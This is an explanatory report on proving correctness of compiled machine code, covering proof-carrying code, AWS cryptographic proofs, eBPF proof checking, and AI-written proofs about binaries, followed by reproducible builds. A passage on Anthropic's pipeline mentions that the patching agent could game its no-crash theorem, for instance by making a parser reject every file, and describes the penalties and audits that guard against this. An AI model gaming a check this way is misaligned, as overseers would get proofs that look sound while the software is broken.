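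### Machine models

A machine model describes the state of a processor: the value in each register, the contents of memory, and the program counter, which holds the position of the next instruction. For each instruction, a rule gives the new state. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used a model of the Alpha processor with rules like these:

- ADDQ rs, op, rd: (σ, pc) → (σ[rd ← (rs + op) mod 2^64], pc + 1)
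- BEQ rs, n: (σ, pc) → (σ, pc + n + 1) if rs = 0, and (σ, pc + 1) otherwise

Here σ stands for the registers and memory, pc for the program counter, and σ[rd ← v] for σ with v in register rd. The first instruction adds, and the second skips n instructions if a register is 0.

People usually write such rules from the manufacturer's manual and can make mistakes. To find the mistakes, they put the model and a real chip into the same state, execute the same instruction on both and compare the results. This reveals a mistake only if the chosen state makes the results differ. For example, the RISC-V instruction `sltu` compares two unsigned numbers. On a 64-bit processor, a model that wrongly treated them as signed would give the same result as the chip whenever both numbers were below 2^63. The model and the chip would give different results for 2^63 and 0, because the bits of 2^63, read as a signed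 number, mean −2^63.

A processor model also omits some details of the real hardware. Necula and Lee left the pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts out of their model of the Alpha, because a complete description would have been hard to trust and the property they were proving didn't depend on these details.

### A proof about five instructions

zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes a project in which AI agents write RISC-V assembly code together with Lean proofs about it. One routine adds two 256-bit numbers, 64 bits at a time. Its first five instructions add the lowest 64 bits. With their standard encodings, starting at an address c, they are:

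```
c        00063383   ld   x7, 0(x12)    x7 = a
c + 4    02063303   ld   x6, 32(x12)   x6 = b
c + 8    006383B3   add  x7, x7, x6    x7 = x7 + x6
c + 12   0063B2B3   sltu x5, x7, x6    x5 = 1 if x7 < x6, else 0
c + 16   02763023   sd   x7, 32(x12)   store x7 in place of b
```

A theorem about code at an address has a precondition and a postcondition. If the machine starts in a state that meets the precondition, it reaches a given later address in a state that meets the postcondition. For these five instructions, the precondition is:

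- The five words above are in memory at address c, and the program counter is c.
- Register x12 holds an address p that is a multiple of 8. Memory holds the unsigned 64-bit numbers a at p and b at p + 32.
- The program may read both places and write to the second, which doesn't overlap the code.

The postcondition is that the program counter is c + 20, memory holds a number s at p + 32, and x5 holds a carry k, which is 0 or 1, such that

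a + b = s + 2^64 · k.

The first part of the proof applies the model's rule for each instruction in turn.

| Program counter after the step | x7 | x6 | x5 | Memory at p + 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c + 4 | a | | | b |
| c + 8 | a | b | | b |
| c + 12 | s = (a + b) mod 2^64 | b | | b |
| c + 16 | s | b | 1 if s < b, else 0 | b |
| c + 20 | s | b | 1 if s < b, else 0 | s |

We still need to show that x5 is the carry. If a + b is less than 2^64, then s = a + b, which is at least b, so x5 is 0 and the equation holds with k = 0. If a + b is 2^64 or more, then s = a + b − 2^64, because the sum of two 64-bit numbers is less than 2 · 2^64. Since a is less than 2^64, s is less than b, so x5 is 1 and the equation holds with k = 1.

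The code is part of the precondition. If someone changes one bit of the fourth word, from 0063B2B3 to 0063A2B3, the instruction becomes `slt`, which compares signed numbers, so the theorem no longer applies to the program in memory. Nobody could prove the same postcondition for the changed code, because that code sets x5 to 1 when a = 2^63 and b = 0, although there is no carry.

Longer proofs join such pieces, using the postcondition of one as the precondition of the next. The whole addition takes 30 instructions, or 120 bytes. A proof about a loop also needs a relation that holds at every iteration, like the ones in the validation of seL4.

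zkSecurity argues that assembly code is easier to reason about than C or Rust, because it has only registers and memory and no undefined behaviour. That is plausible for short routines whose author also writes the proof. The article itself compares working from a compiler's optimised output to detective work.

### Amazon's cryptographic routines

Amazon's *s2n-bignum*, a library of large-integer arithmetic for cryptography, is the main example of this method from before AI systems wrote such proofs. Each function has one version for 64-bit x86 processors and one for 64-bit ARM, written in assembly code and tuned for speed by hand and with an optimiser called SLOTHY. Each version comes with a proof that its mathematical result is correct according to a model of the processor. The proofs are in HOL Light, a proof checker related to HOL4.

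The proofs start from the object file, which contains the machine code that an assembler produced. If the assembler encoded an instruction wrongly, the proof would fail. According to AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud division, an automated job checks the proofs as part of development. AWS says it wanted them because an implementation of X25519, a widely used method for agreeing on keys, had a bug in rarely executed code. The bug made very few connections fail, but at 50 million requests a second, customers noticed.

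Harrison (2024) reports in *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* that Amazon has built the routines into AWS-LC, its open-source cryptographic library. AWS-LC uses them for the arithmetic in elliptic-curve cryptography (*Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*). The collection has since grown beyond integer arithmetic. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes a proof for an encryption routine that accepts inputs from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes and processes five blocks at once. The routine's developers considered the code too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness.

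AWS (2026) lists 36 HOL Light proofs about assembly code for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards meant to withstand quantum computers. These proofs cover correct results, memory safety and constant-time execution. The surrounding C code has 191 proofs for ML-KEM and 193 for ML-DSA, made with a different tool, but they cover only memory safety and type safety. They therefore don't rule out mistakes in the C code that produce wrong results without violating memory or type safety.

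A constant-time proof has to show that two runs with different secrets execute the same instructions in the same order and access the same memory addresses. The five RISC-V instructions above satisfy this for all a and b, since they never branch and their addresses depend only on p. A compiler can't undo this property after the proof, as it can with constant-time source code. The user still has to trust that no single instruction takes longer for some values than for others.

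Such theorems cover a routine but not the code that calls it, which must supply valid addresses and lengths. The problem gets worse when a compiler copies the routine into its callers. a16z crypto's *Formal verification of field kernels* describes arithmetic routines, proved in HOL Light, for a program written in Rust. On Linux, a checker confirms that a compiled test function matches the proved object file byte for byte. But in normal use the compiler inserts the arithmetic into other functions, and no theorem covers the machine code around each copy, so a16z crypto still trusts Rust and LLVM to pass the inputs and outputs correctly.

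### Proof-carrying code

AWS checks its proofs during development, so a user who downloads the library relies on AWS to have checked them. Necula and Lee designed proof-carrying code for an operating system that receives machine code from an untrusted producer. The producer's proof has to show that the code obeys published safety rules, and the receiving machine computes from the code itself what must be proved.

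In their example, a kernel keeps a table with one entry for each process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes later, a data word. A process may read both words of its entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not 0. The process can install machine code in the kernel, which calls that code with the address of the entry in register r0. The precondition is therefore that r0 and r0 + 8 are readable, and that r0 + 8 is writable if memory[r0] is not 0.

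The following program adds 1 to the data word if it is allowed to. Necula and Lee made it slightly awkward to show that hand optimisation does no harm.

```
1   r1 = r0 + 8
2   r0 = memory[r0 + 8]     the data word
3   r2 = memory[r1 - 8]     the tag
4   r0 = r0 + 1
5   if r2 = 0, go to 7
6   memory[r1] = r0
7   return
```

The kernel computes the safety condition by working backwards from the end. Line 7 requires nothing. Line 6 requires that r1 is writable. Because of line 5, this is necessary only if r2 is not 0. Line 4 changes only r0, which the condition doesn't mention so far. Line 3 requires that r1 − 8 is readable, and the kernel replaces r2 in the condition by memory[r1 − 8]. Line 2 requires that r0 + 8 is readable. For line 1, the kernel replaces r1 by r0 + 8, which gives the final condition:

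- r0 + 8 is readable,
- r0 + 8 − 8 is readable, and
- if memory[r0 + 8 − 8] is not 0, then r0 + 8 is writable.

The producer's proof must derive this condition from the precondition. The only step that isn't immediate is showing that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0 in 64-bit arithmetic, which is true for every valid register value.

Suppose an attacker deletes line 5 before the program arrives. The kernel then computes a stricter condition, that r0 + 8 is writable regardless of the tag. The old proof doesn't establish this, so the kernel rejects the program. The attacker can't construct a new proof, because the condition doesn't follow from the precondition. Altering only the proof doesn't help, because the kernel accepts only a valid proof of the condition it has computed.

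Suppose instead that someone changes line 4 to add 1,000. The safety condition stays the same, so the old proof still passes. The changed program stores the wrong number, but only where it is allowed to write. Necula and Lee proved that if the safety condition computed from a program has a proof, and the program starts in a state that meets the precondition, then the program never makes a forbidden access. This holds for any code and proof, so no change to either can get unsafe code past a correct checker.

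Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select the incoming network packets an application needs. They took their measurements on a 175 MHz Alpha processor.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
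| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The core of the proof checker took about five pages of C. Generating a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help. Once accepted, the filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent filters in the interpreter that operating systems then used, because the kernel had nothing left to check while they ran. After 1,200 packets, about a second of traffic on the measured network, the TCP filter had saved as much time over the interpreter as checking its proof had taken. Compared with machine code that had safety checks inserted, the filter needed 28,000 packets to make up that time.

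The safety rules allowed the packet filters to read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory, and jump only forwards. A filter that rejects every packet obeys these rules, so proving that a filter obeys them does not prove that its results are correct. The method can express stronger requirements, such as that a program releases a lock before it returns, but the receiver has to write them down. The same safety rules work for every filter, but each filter would need its own specification of correct results.

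In a 1997 paper, Necula applied the method to assembly-language extensions of ML programs. He also proved that the checker's encoding of rules and proofs represents them faithfully. The program that computes the safety condition remained part of the trusted base. Later systems, such as the one with fewer than 2,700 trusted lines, reduced that base.

### Proofs for Linux kernel extensions

Linux lets users load small programs written in a bytecode called eBPF into its kernel. The kernel normally checks each program with its own analyser, the eBPF verifier, instead of requiring a proof. The verifier rejects programs it can't show to be safe. To stay fast, it tracks the possible values of each register separately, so it loses the relationships between registers.

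*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up n bytes, where n is between 0 and 800, and the second may use at most the remaining 800 − n, so the second ends at byte 800 at the latest. The verifier tracks only the separate ranges of the second record's start and length, each 0 to 800, so it calculates that the record might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

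*eBPF Certificate Framework* (Sun and Su, October 2025) presented a remedy, and the following month Sun proposed it to the Linux developers as a series of patches (*bpf*, 2025). When the verifier is about to reject a program, it pauses and writes a formula that is true when the program reaches this point and breaks the safety rule. It sends the formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where the solver cvc5 tries to prove that no values satisfy it. The kernel checks the proof and continues its analysis. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

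With this addition, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 previously rejected programs. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the largest took about three seconds to check. Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only the checker, which has about 5,000.

When Cai and colleagues tried to formalise the checker, they found 13 bugs in those 5,000 lines. For two kinds of proof step, the checker accepted any equation without examining it. In Sun's own test programs, 7.2% of all proof steps were unchecked.

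Another bug concerned a rule for comparing two products with a common factor a. The rule replaces y · a < x · a with the statement that y and x differ, a is not 0, and y < x holds exactly when a is positive. This is correct for ordinary integers but can fail for signed 8-bit numbers. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product 64 · 2 = 128 wraps round to −128, which is less than 0, so the original comparison is true. The replacement is false, because a is positive but 64 < 0 is false. Anything follows from such a contradiction, so Cai and colleagues could build a forged 13-step proof that the checker accepted for every formula, including formulas that describe a real violation.

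They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if no values satisfy the formula. Connecting its C code to the verified Lean version took more than 65,000 lines of proof. Keel rejects the forged proofs and runs 1.3 times as fast as the original checker. But an ordinary C compiler still translates Keel's C code, so the proof doesn't cover the machine code.

The trusted base also includes the eBPF verifier, which generates the formula and makes every decision for which it doesn't request help. These proofs are about bytecode. After accepting a program, the kernel translates it into the processor's own instructions, and the proof wouldn't cover a bug in that translation. For tests reported in November 2026, Cai and colleagues applied Sun's patches to Linux 6.19.

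### Ethereum's deposit contract

Ethereum is a blockchain that stores small programs called contracts as bytecode, which its nodes execute according to the rules of the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM). Anyone can read a contract's bytecode from the chain, and nobody can replace the bytecode of the contracts discussed here. This makes it unusually easy to check that a theorem about the bytecode applies to the program that runs.

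To become validators, who maintain the chain, people pay a stake, typically 32 ether, into the deposit contract. By 7 October 2026 it had accepted 2,565,727 deposits. It combines them in a Merkle tree, where each pair of entries has a digest, each pair of those digests has its own digest, and so on up to a single digest that covers the whole list. The tree has room for about 4.3 billion deposits, but the contract stores only 32 intermediate digests and updates one of them for each deposit. It isn't obvious that this shortcut always gives the same final digest as the full tree.

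The company Runtime Verification set out to prove the shortcut correct. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* reports that the researchers first proved it correct for an abstract model. They then wrote by hand what the bytecode must do for each step of the model, and used a formal semantics of the EVM to verify that the compiled bytecode does this. Working on the bytecode also exposed bugs in the Vyper compiler. One made a function return a wrong byte in its padding, which a proof about the source code could not have revealed.

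eth2book's *The Deposit Contract* reports that developers began to rewrite the contract in another language, Solidity, around April 2020, amid concerns about the Vyper compiler. Runtime Verification published a proof for the new version that June, as *deposit contract verification* (2020) records. The contract went live on 14 October.

eth2book describes the bytecode on the chain as verified. But the June proof was about the output of version 0.6.8 of the Solidity compiler, as Baek notes, while version 0.6.11 produced the 6,358 bytes on the chain. The theorem therefore didn't cover the bytes that people have been using since. A reader could have discovered this by comparing the two.

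Baek's own theorem, one of several that AI agents proved about binaries in autumn 2026, concerns the deployed bytes. By the theorem, if the contract's storage correctly represents a list of deposits, then after any sequence of valid blocks it represents that list followed by exactly the deposits the contract has accepted since, in order, and the final digest is that of the full tree. The theorem relies on an EVM model that passes all 34,205 official test cases for the rules in force since May 2025.

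Baek checked that the theorem is about the right program by requesting the contract's code from three separately operated services. All three returned the same bytes that appear in the proof. A user who runs an Ethereum node can make the same comparison without these services.

The theorem also assumes that the storage is correct at the start, so matching bytes are not quite enough. Baek proved this for a newly deployed contract under current rules, but hasn't checked the storage of the live contract, which has been in use since 2020. Someone would have to reconstruct all the deposits from the public record and compare the result with the stored digests. The theorem also doesn't cover blocks after Ethereum's next upgrade, which will change the rules that the model describes.

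For code proved in this way, the user doesn't have to trust a compiler, an assembler or the semantics of a source language. The user still has to trust the machine model, the proof checker and the code that calls the proved routine, and judge whether the theorem states the right property. With proof-carrying code and eBPF, the program that works out the safety condition must also be correct. An untrusted author can still send a program that obeys every safety rule but computes the wrong result. The author can also send bytes that differ from those in the theorem, and a user who doesn't compare the two won't notice.

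## What have AI agents proved about compiled programs, and are those the programs people run?

In autumn 2026, three teams published proofs about whole compiled programs: Anthropic with the company Theorem, the security firm Zellic with its partner V12, and Google DeepMind. AI models wrote the proofs or helped to write them. Earlier proofs about machine code mostly covered short pieces, but the largest program in the new proofs has about 140,000 instructions.

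### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem worked on 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports. The developers of these libraries maintain fuzz tests, also known as harnesses. A fuzz test is a short function that takes a sequence of bytes, calls the library with it and crashes if it detects an error. A fuzz test for `clamp` could look like this:

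```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    int v[3];                            /* x, lo and hi */
    if (size < sizeof v) return 0;
    memcpy(v, data, sizeof v);
    if (v[1] > v[2]) return 0;           /* skip if lo > hi */
    int r = clamp(v[0], v[1], v[2]);
    if (r < v[1] || r > v[2]) abort();   /* crash on a wrong result */
    return 0;
}
```

The three numbers take up 12 bytes, so a proof that the test never crashes covers 2^96 combinations, of which a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction.

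Lim and colleagues describe how the pipeline, named OSS-Verify, produces such a theorem. An ordinary compiler first turns the library and the fuzz test into one RISC-V executable. The executable is statically linked, which means that the file contains all the code it needs, including the C library that supplies functions such as `memcpy`. A program then combines the executable with Theorem's formal semantics of RISC-V and of Linux processes. For an executable P, the resulting theorem has this form:

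for every input d smaller than 64 MB and every environment e, P exits normally when it runs on d in e.

The environment determines where the program's memory lies and how the operating system responds to each request. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a normal exit as one without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The program must also terminate. The only handwritten part of the theorem is the fuzz test, which already existed. The 64 MB limit is a parameter, and anyone who raises it must repeat the proof.

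A C program that reads past the end of an array often carries on with whatever value it finds there, so proving only that it never crashes would be a weak guarantee. The compiler therefore adds two sets of checks to C and C++ code. AddressSanitizer stops the program when it detects an invalid memory access, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer stops it on many kinds of undefined behaviour. A proof that the binary with these checks never crashes also rules out every error they would detect.

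The fuzz test is the specification, and this one checks only the range, so a `clamp` that always returns `lo` would again pass. Some real fuzz tests check more. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and aborts when the output differs from the input, the theorem guarantees that decompression recovers the original input, as the lean-zip theorem does.

### Bugs, patches and public proofs

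Claude proved such theorems for 239 fuzz tests in Rocq. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report. The proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Lim and colleagues write that token cost, the cost of the text the model processes and writes, is one of the things that must come down before such proofs become routine.

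Claude also found hundreds of bugs. OpenNET gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, now registered as CVE-2026-56132. Other bugs appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, so fuzzing is unlikely to find them.

When a bug makes the theorem false, Claude patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem about the patched binary. The agent could cheat by, for instance, making a parser reject every file so that it is unlikely to crash. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalise patches, give the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and log and audit every patch. The final theorem is about the patched library and doesn't cover unpatched releases, which still have the bug.

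Two of the project's other results prove more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and proved that it matches a formal description of the standard interpreter, CPython. The two interpreters gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. The interpreter proof used Verus, which verifies Rust source code, so the Rust compiler still has to be trusted.

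Proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries are public. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of these libraries and found that, on average, 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs appear in its fuzz test.

| Library | Purpose | Functions in the proved fuzz test |
|---|---|---|
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 33.3% |
| zstd | Compression | 30.3% |
| cJSON | Reading and writing JSON data | 6.5% |
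| libpcap | Capturing network traffic | 9.4% |

These percentages leave out functions that the library calls internally, so they may understate how much of the code a proof covers. But a function that appears in the test can still have a bug that the theorem doesn't rule out, like the out-of-bounds second read. Lim and colleagues' own tests, which allow any legal sequence of calls, cover 89.3% of the functions on average. They found new bugs by fuzzing the libraries with these tests, and have published the tests as challenges for others to prove.

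Lim and colleagues' counts are hard to dismiss, even though the group has spent a decade on fuzzing and has its own method to promote. Theorems about 239 test programs don't justify a headline that AI has verified 123 libraries.

### An x86 program from start to exit

Few people use these libraries on RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run them on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual C library on Linux desktops and servers. The RISC-V proofs use musl, which is much simpler.

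Zellic and V12 began work on x86 in mid-September 2026, using AI models and expert guidance. On 30 October they published a Lean proof about a statically linked program that uses glibc. The proof covers the whole process, from `execve`, the system call that starts a program, to `exit_group`, the one that ends it. This includes glibc's setup and the program's memory allocation, input and output.

The set-up is a large part of the difficulty. For plain C programs, glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, as musl does on RISC-V. One function that glibc calls at this stage is `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text:

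| | musl on RISC-V | glibc on the tested x86 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 14 | 316 |
| Jumps | 4 | 45 |
| Return instructions | 1 | 12 |

Glibc contains several versions of `strcmp` and chooses one when a program starts, depending on the processor. The version in the table uses AVX-512 instructions, which handle many bytes at once and aren't available on every x86 processor. To prove anything about it, the team had to model these instructions and reason about code optimised by hand for speed.

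The theorem covers every run and guarantees that any run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash or get stuck during glibc's set-up, but limits what the program can output if it does. A program that always crashed before `main` could therefore satisfy the theorem. CakeML's exception for memory has a similar weakness.

Leip lists several assumptions. The kernel must grant every memory request, nothing outside the process may interfere with it, and the user must not have changed glibc's behaviour through its tuning options. The processor must also match the one in the team's development machine.

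Comparing digests doesn't check that last assumption. If a user copies the proved file to a computer whose processor lacks AVX-512, the digest stays the same, but glibc chooses another version of `strcmp`, and the processor executes instructions that the theorem doesn't cover. The user would have to compare the processor as well as the file.

The model covers only single-threaded programs that load at a fixed address, whereas Linux distributions commonly build programs to load at a random address as a defence against attacks. Zellic and V12 call the release a research preview and plan to publish more results over the following weeks. They want their framework to make such proofs efficient for widely used x86 software. For now, their result is mainly evidence that a proof through glibc is possible.

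### Signal's messages

Google DeepMind's project began with libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app, which millions of people use. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of libsignal's machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean, although Kohli and Chaudhuri wrote "over three million" when they announced the result.

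The proofs cover two parts of the Signal protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two people agree on their first shared key, and the Triple Ratchet keeps replacing the keys as they exchange messages. The properties are these:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an attacker cannot learn the key that the handshake produces.
- **Authentication:** an attacker cannot pass off a message as coming from someone else.
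- **Forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, later messages become secret again under certain conditions.

These properties are much stronger than the absence of crashes, but proofs of them depend on assumptions about the underlying cryptography that nobody can prove outright. Some of the proofs are computational, meaning they treat attackers as programs with limited computing power and assume that such programs cannot break the cryptographic building blocks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that these proofs consider only attackers without a quantum computer. A separate proof shows that the handshake stays secret against a future quantum attacker, but it is symbolic, meaning it assumes that encrypted messages can be read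 only with the right key.

One agent drafted the specifications in Lean with human guidance, and people approved them. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, a step that Chaudhuri and colleagues call gatekeeping. An agent therefore can't get a proof accepted by weakening the theorem.

Gatekeeping doesn't help if the approved specification is wrong. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics, only 0.4% of the length of the proofs but far more than most users could judge. AI models also helped write the requirements. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report, identifies the models as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents marked about 1% of the codebase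 for closer human review.

The team tested the specifications by putting two old bugs back into the program. One made it save an insecure session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two people reconnected. For each bug, the agents proved that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is useful evidence, because a specification that guaranteed too little might still have held with the bugs present. But two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both in advance. The agents also found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier scientific analysis of the Double Ratchet, the predecessor of the Triple Ratchet, though none was a bug in Signal's code.

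### Which Signal binary has the proof?

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that theirs are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security to the "unmodified code" of a widely used implementation. That description applies to the libsignal library, but the binary is a small command-line program that uses the library to set up sessions between two people and exchange their messages. Antipov identifies the program as libsignal-cli, built specially for the project with version 0.105.4 of libsignal. The proofs cover about 560 KB of its code, or 140,000 four-byte instructions.

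Phones use AArch64 processors too, so the proved code is closer to what people run than the RISC-V tests are. But Signal's users run the app, and the proof does not cover the Android or iOS versions (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026, *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*). It also leaves out group chats, conversations across several devices, side channels such as timing, and key generation.

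Leaving out key generation matters. If an app generated predictable keys, an attacker could work them out and read the messages, even though the theorems about the command-line program would all still be true.

WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger also use versions of the Signal protocol. A theorem about libsignal's machine code doesn't extend to them automatically, even where the protocol is the same. Antipov mentions independent research from 2026 that found differences between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp Web.

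Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said that the work had increased his confidence in the privacy protections of Signal's code. That is reasonable for someone who knows the source, because agents examined the same library code in detail and found no new flaws in the parts they covered. A user needs more evidence to confirm that the app on a particular phone has the proved properties.

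### The three proofs compared

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | No crash, memory error or failed assertion for inputs under 64 MB | Every run that reaches `main` ends as specified | Secrecy and authenticity of messages between two people |
| Proved binary | 239 fuzz tests, linked with the libraries they test | One program, linked with glibc | One command-line program, linked with libsignal |
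| Machine model | RISC-V and single-threaded Linux processes | 64-bit x86 and single-threaded Linux processes, for one processor | AArch64 |
| Proof | About 180 million lines of Rocq | Lean | About 6.5 million lines of Lean |
| To trust besides the checker | Fuzz tests, theorem statements and machine model | Theorem statement, machine model and listed assumptions | About 26,000 lines of specifications and semantics |
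| Effort | Claude wrote the proofs and patches; auditors reviewed the patches | About six weeks to the first release | Four weeks, with five people directing the agents |
| What people usually run | The library inside another program, on x86 or ARM | Dynamically linked programs on many kinds of processor | Signal's apps |

Line counts are a poor measure of what each team achieved, because the properties, programs and languages differ. The last row, which matters more to users, shows that the proved binary in all three projects is one the researchers built for the proof.

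### Why the user's file has different bytes

The same function, compiled in the same way, can have different bytes in two programs. On AArch64, an instruction that calls another function contains the distance to that function, counted in instructions. If the function begins 4,096 bytes after the call, the distance is 1,024 instructions and the call is encoded as 94000400. If a second program has 64 more bytes of code between the two, the distance is 1,040 instructions and the encoding is 94000410. Both calls are correct, but the two files have different digests, and a theorem about the exact bytes of the first does not apply to the second.

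A dynamically linked program's file contains its own code and the names of the libraries it needs, which the operating system finds and loads when the program starts. If the user updates glibc, the program's file and its digest stay the same, but different instructions run. To apply a theorem about the whole process, the user would also have to compare the digest of every library, and somebody would have to extend the machine model to cover the loader.

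The RISC-V binaries also differ from shipped ones because they include sanitizers, which distributors normally leave out to save time and memory. One can still argue that the shipped binary is safe. If the sanitizers' checks never stop the program, the source has none of the errors they detect, at least when the program is used as in the fuzz test. A correct compiler would then also produce a safe binary without the checks. But this argument assumes that the compiler inserted every check correctly and translated the shipped version faithfully, and a main reason for proving the binary was to avoid relying on the compiler. The argument also fails where a library has separate code for each processor, as many fast libraries do.

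The patches are easier to apply to other systems than the theorems are. Once a library's developers accept a correction to its source, everyone who compiles the new version benefits, whatever their processor or C library. For most users, Claude's discovery of bugs in the 123 libraries has so far been more useful than the theorems about the patched versions.

### What would join a theorem to a shipped file

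A build can enforce the connection between a proof and the compiled program, as it does for the arithmetic routines that a16z crypto proved. HOL Light loads the compiled routine only if every byte matches an expected list. When the developers change the routine, they have to write the new list from the reviewed instructions. The project's guide warns them not to copy the bytes from the compiled file, because the comparison would then succeed whatever the file contained.

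The guarantee still depends on the platform. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* records the same exact match on ARM Macs as on Linux. On Intel Macs, the compiler adds a few instructions around the proved arithmetic. The build checks that these are exactly the expected ones, but no theorem covers what they do.

The same comparison would work for libsignal-cli, since anyone with the proved file can compute its digest. It wouldn't help people who use the Signal app. For them, DeepMind would have to prove properties of the library file inside the app and of the code that the rest of the app uses to call it. Each new version would need a new check, and new proofs wherever the bytes had changed. According to Antipov, DeepMind has released its proofs and tools but hasn't disclosed what the experiment cost or announced a commercial service. It is therefore unclear how soon other developers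 could afford this work.

Anthropic and Theorem's pipeline is better suited to changes because it automatically generates the theorem for each new binary. Lim and colleagues see three extensions as necessary: cheaper proofs, proofs that can be shared by programs containing the same library, and models of more processors and operating-system features. Sharing would help most with libraries such as zlib, which many programs contain. It would require theorems that cover every permitted use of the library's functions, because a theorem about one complete test program can't be transferred to another.

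Someone who runs the binaries that these teams proved correct doesn't have to trust the compiler, the linker or the AI agents that wrote the proofs. They still have to trust the machine model, the specification or fuzz test, the proof checker and the computer it runs on, and the stated assumptions about the processor and the operating system. Someone who installs the usual copy must also trust the compiler, the linker, the C library and the surrounding program. An untrusted author could hide a flaw in a function that the fuzz test never calls, or compile the proved source with different options, and still advertise the library as formally verified.

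## Can users confirm that a binary was built from the source that was proved?

Most people install binaries that someone else compiled. Even if a program's source has been proved correct, whoever compiled it could have used different source or added code during the build. Checking the binary against its published digest doesn't rule this out, because the builder computed the digest from the finished file.

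The usual remedy is for other people to repeat the build. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. If several independent people rebuild a program and all get the published digest, an attacker who tampered with the published binary would have had to compromise all of them as well as the original builder.

*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2024) traces the practice to the company Cygnus, which made GCC and other GNU tools reproducible in the 1990s. Developers of the Linux distribution Debian discussed the idea in the early 2000s, but many thought it couldn't be done. Bitcoin Core adopted it in 2011 so that users could check that nobody had altered the program to steal their money. The Tor Browser followed two years later.

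### Why two builds of the same source differ

Suppose the program that contains `clamp` also prints the time it was compiled, which the C compiler inserts as text. If one person compiles the program at 10:15:07 and another at 10:15:08, the two files differ in one byte, which is the character 7 in one and 8 in the other. Their digests are completely different, and nobody can tell from the digests whether the files differ because of the compilation time or a backdoor.

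By November 2023, Debian's developers had categorised 422 such problems. Drexel and colleagues attribute 30% of them to timestamps, 17% to randomness and 16% to paths. openSUSE's *Reproducible Builds Status*, a working list for another distribution, gives current examples of several other causes.

| Cause | How it changes the binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Compilers, archivers and documentation tools record the current time | Tools use a fixed time that the build supplies |
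| Build path | The compiler records the directory in which it ran | Record relative paths, or always use the same directory |
| File order | The operating system lists files in no fixed order, and the linker joins them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Parallelism | Several jobs run at once and finish in a different order each time | Combine the results in a fixed order, or run one job at a time |
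| Randomness | Tools generate random names or identifiers | Derive them from the file's contents, or fix the random seed |
| Processor | The compiler uses whatever instructions the build machine offers | Name one processor model for all builds |

Many tools now read the time from a variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which holds a number of seconds since the start of 1970. If it is set to 1700000000, they all record 14 November 2023, 22:13:20 UTC, whatever the clock shows.

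File order can also change the distances encoded in calls between functions, so a theorem about the exact bytes of one build may not apply to another.

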